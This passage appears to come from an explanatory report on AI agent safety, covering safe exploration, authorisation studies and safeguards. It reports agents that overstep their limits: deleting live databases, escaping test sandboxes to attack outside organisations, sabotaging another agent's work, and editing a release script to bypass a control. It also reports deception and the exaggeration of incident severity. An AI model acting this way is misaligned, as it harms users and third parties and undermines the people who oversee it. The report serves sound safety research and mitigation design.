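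A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. In the September case, the version history was on the same machine as the files, and the agent ruined both. In November, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted a year of law professor William Baude's lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't touch, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

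However, publicised incidents are a biased sample. Users have little reason to write about a bad command if an access limit blocks it or a backup quickly repairs the damage. Most well-known cases will therefore involve a failed safeguard, regardless of how often agents make the underlying mistake. Measured rates, such as the 32.6 per cent of web actions and the 43 per cent of identifiers, are better evidence of how often agents act on false assumptions, although both come from fairly weak models.

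Access limits also depend on people understanding the system correctly. Lemkin's team didn't know that the two versions of the app shared a database, and Crane didn't know what his token could do. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. An agent that checked the volume's contents could have caught an error the people had missed.

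Backups and access limits help even less against false reports. The agent that praised the bonding station deleted nothing and needed only permission to read data. If a manager had relied on its report and left a faulty process running, there would have been no earlier version to restore.

Even human approval can fail to prevent damage if the agent's request repeats its false belief. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane whether it could delete an unneeded staging volume, he might well have agreed. A safer request would use Railway's records to show him that the volume held the live database.

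## Does discovering more possible actions make an agent safer?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably have left the volume alone if it had known what was on it. Cases like this suggest that agents become safer as they learn more about their environments, because an agent that can predict the effects of its commands should cause fewer accidents. An agent that also knows its own limits can report that a task is impossible or ask for help instead of faking a result.

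An agent that explores more finds more actions its designers did not foresee, and some of those are harmful or forbidden. Exploring can itself do damage, because sometimes the only way to learn what a command does is to run it.

### When an experiment is worth the risk

In the safe-exploration problem, an agent has to try actions to learn their effects, but it cannot undo some of those effects. Call an action that the agent takes in order to learn something a probe. A probe is worth making only if

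V > p × H

where V is the value of what it reveals, p is the probability that it causes irreversible harm, and H is the size of that harm.

Suppose an agent isn't sure whether a clean-up command deletes only test data, and finding out would save a developer $100 worth of work. In a game that restarts after a mistake, the harm might be equivalent to $1, so the agent should try the command even if it expects to fail. If the command might instead delete a live database whose loss would cost $1 million, trying it is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the command is harmless still faces an expected loss of $10,000, a hundred times what it could save.

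Safeguards can reduce the expected loss. Suppose a backup restores the database 99 per cent of the time, with $2,000 of lost work. A mistake then costs an average of 0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,980. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, the expected loss is about $120, which is still too much. If the agent first reads the configuration, which reduces the chance of a mistake to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 without the backup and about $12 with it. In this example, the probe is worthwhile only if the agent has the backup and reads the configuration first.

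EvoBelief could run hundreds of experiments because a failed one wasted only a few steps. An agent that experimented as freely on a live database would be dangerous. The formula also doesn't correct for an agent's false beliefs, because the agent has to estimate p itself. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, so it would have set p close to zero and gone ahead even if it had used the formula. When H is very large, it is therefore safer for a person or the harness to decide which probes the agent may make.

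### Accidents that better knowledge could prevent

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) recounts a disclosure Anthropic made in July 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained access to real systems that were supposed to be out of reach and compromised three outside organisations. The models acted on the false assumption that everything they could access was part of the exercise.

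Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents identifies two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. A more accurate picture of the environment would help with the first problem but would do little about the second, since a reckless agent can know what its action will do and take it anyway.

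Better perception could also prevent some accidents with household robots, such as when the simulated robot failed to recognise a knife and brought it to a toddler.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, offers some evidence that a more capable model can also be more open about its limits. In one test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

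Astra's greater knowledge is only one possible reason for this improvement. OpenAI also changed how it trains models to respect limits. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, and Astra's reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. But Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so stated suspicion cannot explain the whole difference.

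### Why a successful action may still be forbidden

Feedback usually doesn't show that an action is forbidden, as with the heirloom bowl in the kitchen example. An agent that learns only from feedback will learn that a forbidden action works, and if it also earns a reward for the result, it may learn to repeat the action.

Kanchi's experiments show what can happen when an agent becomes aware of such an action. Two copies of the same model each had to get a software release through a shared build system before a deadline. Written instructions assigned one release to each agent, but the system let either agent cancel or restart the other's work. Kanchi calls these actions "permitted" because the platform doesn't block them, even though the agent has no authority to take them.

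Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on its own result or on how far it beat the other agent, whether the prompt listed interference as an option, and whether the prompt stated what interference would achieve. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Reward | Option listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
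|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | no | yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | no | yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beating the other agent | yes | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | yes | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every run, the agents had a tool for interfering, but none used it until the prompt pointed out the option. When they competed, telling them the effect of using it made them interfere much more. Being able to predict an action's effects helped these agents do deliberate harm, although that ability is supposed to prevent accidents.

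The option was listed, which a model may take as encouragement to use it. A model might be more hesitant about an action it discovered itself. The competition was also severe, and the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs. Simulations showed that it could have finished by playing perfectly, but the models may have had no realistic way to win honestly.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had the same knowledge but interfered in none of 100 runs in smaller tests. Sonnet 5.5 identified the shortcut in its reasoning and rejected it because it would harm the other participant. The two models cited harm or fairness in about 88 per cent of their refusals, but mentioned whose work it was in only about 28 per cent. A model that refuses mainly because an action is harmful might still take an unauthorised action that looks harmless.

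A model that refuses a request in conversation may still act on it when given tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations rose substantially when models had tools they could run, even with prompts that the models fully refused when they could only write text.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents doing more than they were asked. In its opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them. The researchers left the unauthorised actions technically possible but gave each task an authorised solution. They ran four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort.

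The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Overall, reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious instructions did (23.5 per cent compared with 17.6).

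Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of overstepping in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, which tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent drafting an email already has all the contact details it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent, but it completed just 27 per cent of the tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep.

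Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models overstep more often. The pattern is clear across all the models they tested but much weaker among the capable ones. The largest Qwen model overstepped in 43 per cent of runs and a much smaller one in 61 per cent, although both completed about 92 per cent of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authority, but three of their four models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, so there was little variation in completion rates with which to detect one.

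Neither study estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. The Qwen model with the highest rate had carried out half of those trial runs, so this selection may have raised its rate in particular. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, however, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping in 86 per cent of the tasks the researchers analysed.

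Developers report similar behaviour in their own models. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding usually comes from being too eager to finish and from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that Mythos 5 was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, so more knowledge alone would not have prevented them. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely to ignore explicit constraints, but that in rare cases it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

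In September 2026, such behaviour contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original request without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". These two changes may be connected, because a model that gives up less easily will probably try more unusual routes to its goal, but neither article shows that one caused the other.

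### Shortcuts that test designers did not intend

An unintended shortcut in a test is a possible action that the designers overlooked or failed to block. The best-known recent example began in July 2026. According to Kanchi, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the incident centered on especially difficult problems from a cybersecurity benchmark.

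OpenAI later tested for the same tendency by giving models extremely hard security problems and planting an easier way to get the answer, which required attacking part of the test's infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use this shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement reports 48 per cent for the same kind of test, without naming a reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never tried the shortcut, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs.

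Astra did not repeat its perfect record in a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, which put it in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

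In the runs the institute examined, which were especially likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the limits of its task but still often exceeded them. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, its attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But Anthropic's models misread evidence that they were on the real internet, so an agent's belief that its environment is simulated is a poor safeguard.

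### What practical measures achieve

Several safeguards let an agent learn about its environment while limiting the damage it can do. The table shows measured effects for three of them.

| Measure | Model | Outcome | Without | With | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More explicit ban on internet access | GPT-6 Astra | runs with attacks outside the exercise | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 | OpenAI |
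| Policy on when to ask for confirmation | GPT-5.6 Sol | misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | OpenAI |
| Policy on when to ask for confirmation | GPT-6 Astra | misaligned outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% | OpenAI |
| Blocking actions on others' work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | runs in which the other agent missed its deadline | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Kanchi |
| Blocking actions on others' work | DeepSeek V3.2 | runs in which the other agent missed its deadline | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Kanchi |

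**Explicit statements of authority** are easy to write, and the first row suggests that they can work very well. They supply information that the environment doesn't, but they cover only what their author thought of, and models can ignore them. In another OpenAI test, models met a barrier such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent.

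Requiring confirmation helps most when a model would otherwise often act without authorisation. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a confirmation policy required models to pause for the user's approval in certain cases, such as before some purchases. It reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. Astra's rate of improper data disclosure was about the same with the policy (4.5 per cent) as without it (4.3 per cent).

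Zhang and colleagues likewise found that agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the runs in which they did not. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, because a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, but a real user may approve requests without reading them. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

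**Read-only probing**, which means looking at files, settings or records without changing them, is the natural way to lower p. It would have exposed several of the false assumptions behind the database deletions. But reading can also exceed an agent's authority. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a sales target stored somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps. In Cao and colleagues' tests, nearly every model overstepped most often by collecting too much data, and this tended to happen in the first half of a run. An agent therefore needs limits on what it may read as well as on what it may change.

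**Rehearsal in a sandbox** lets an agent try a destructive command on a copy. The result is useful only if the copy behaves like the original. If the copy contains links to live folders or shares a live database, the command can still affect live data. The sandbox must also keep the agent contained. The Hugging Face incident began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Reversible actions reduce H instead of p. A delay before deletion, such as the 48 hours that Railway added to its API, gives someone time to notice a mistake. The delay does not help recall a message or retrieve a file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

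**Narrow permissions** remove the forbidden action altogether when an administrator can specify it. Kanchi doubts that organisations can do this for every task, because assignments change hourly, much faster than access rights. The approach in the last rows of the table avoids this difficulty by checking each action against a record of who is responsible for what, but somebody has to keep that record up to date.

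A harness that lists every available action saves an agent from trying invalid commands, but Kanchi's factorial experiment suggests that the list may also draw the agent's attention to actions it shouldn't take. A safer list would include only the actions the agent is authorized to take.

Any of these measures can appear to succeed by making the agent less useful. When Cao and colleagues tried a harness that separates planning from execution, the share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B overstepped fell from 61 to 8 per cent. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the success rate fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

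### Are external limits enough?

Some engineers would say that an agent's knowledge hardly matters if the harness blocks every forbidden action. OpenAI's results give this view some support. The company tested restrictions without its usual system-level controls, and says many of those controls would plausibly have stopped models from getting around the warnings.

Kanchi's second experiment is a more direct test. Two agents each handled one security incident and had to share a slot for urgent work. Both could meet their deadlines if they respected each other's priority. With no limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs. A simple program then blocked every action on the other agent's incident. This stopped all such interference by design, but it also eliminated the missed deadlines, and both agents finished in every run.

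An agent could also take the shared slot from the other agent by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. The program could not block this tactic, because it used only actions that the agent had authority to take. This happened in a few runs even with the limits in place. In one run, in which another model replaced the program as the judge of actions, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. The judge looked only at whose incident an action named, and in a separate demonstration it blocked an action that would have helped the other agent.

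A limit can therefore fail because its designer did not foresee what an allowed action could achieve. To write a rule against exaggerating severity, the designer has to know that severity controls the slot and that an agent might exploit this. Kanchi also cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that some violations depend on how several actions relate to each other, so no check on individual actions can catch them without false alarms.

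An agent may also be able to change the limits on its actions. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a safeguard allowed live releases only from the main version of the code. The user had asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed version, so GPT-6 Astra edited the release script to allow an exception. A limit of this kind, like a backup, works only if the agent can't change it.

Designers can find these gaps by letting an agent explore a disposable copy of a system, with fake data and no connection to the outside, and then writing limits against the harmful actions it finds. They would need to repeat this whenever the system or the model changed, because a stronger model might find actions that an earlier one had missed.
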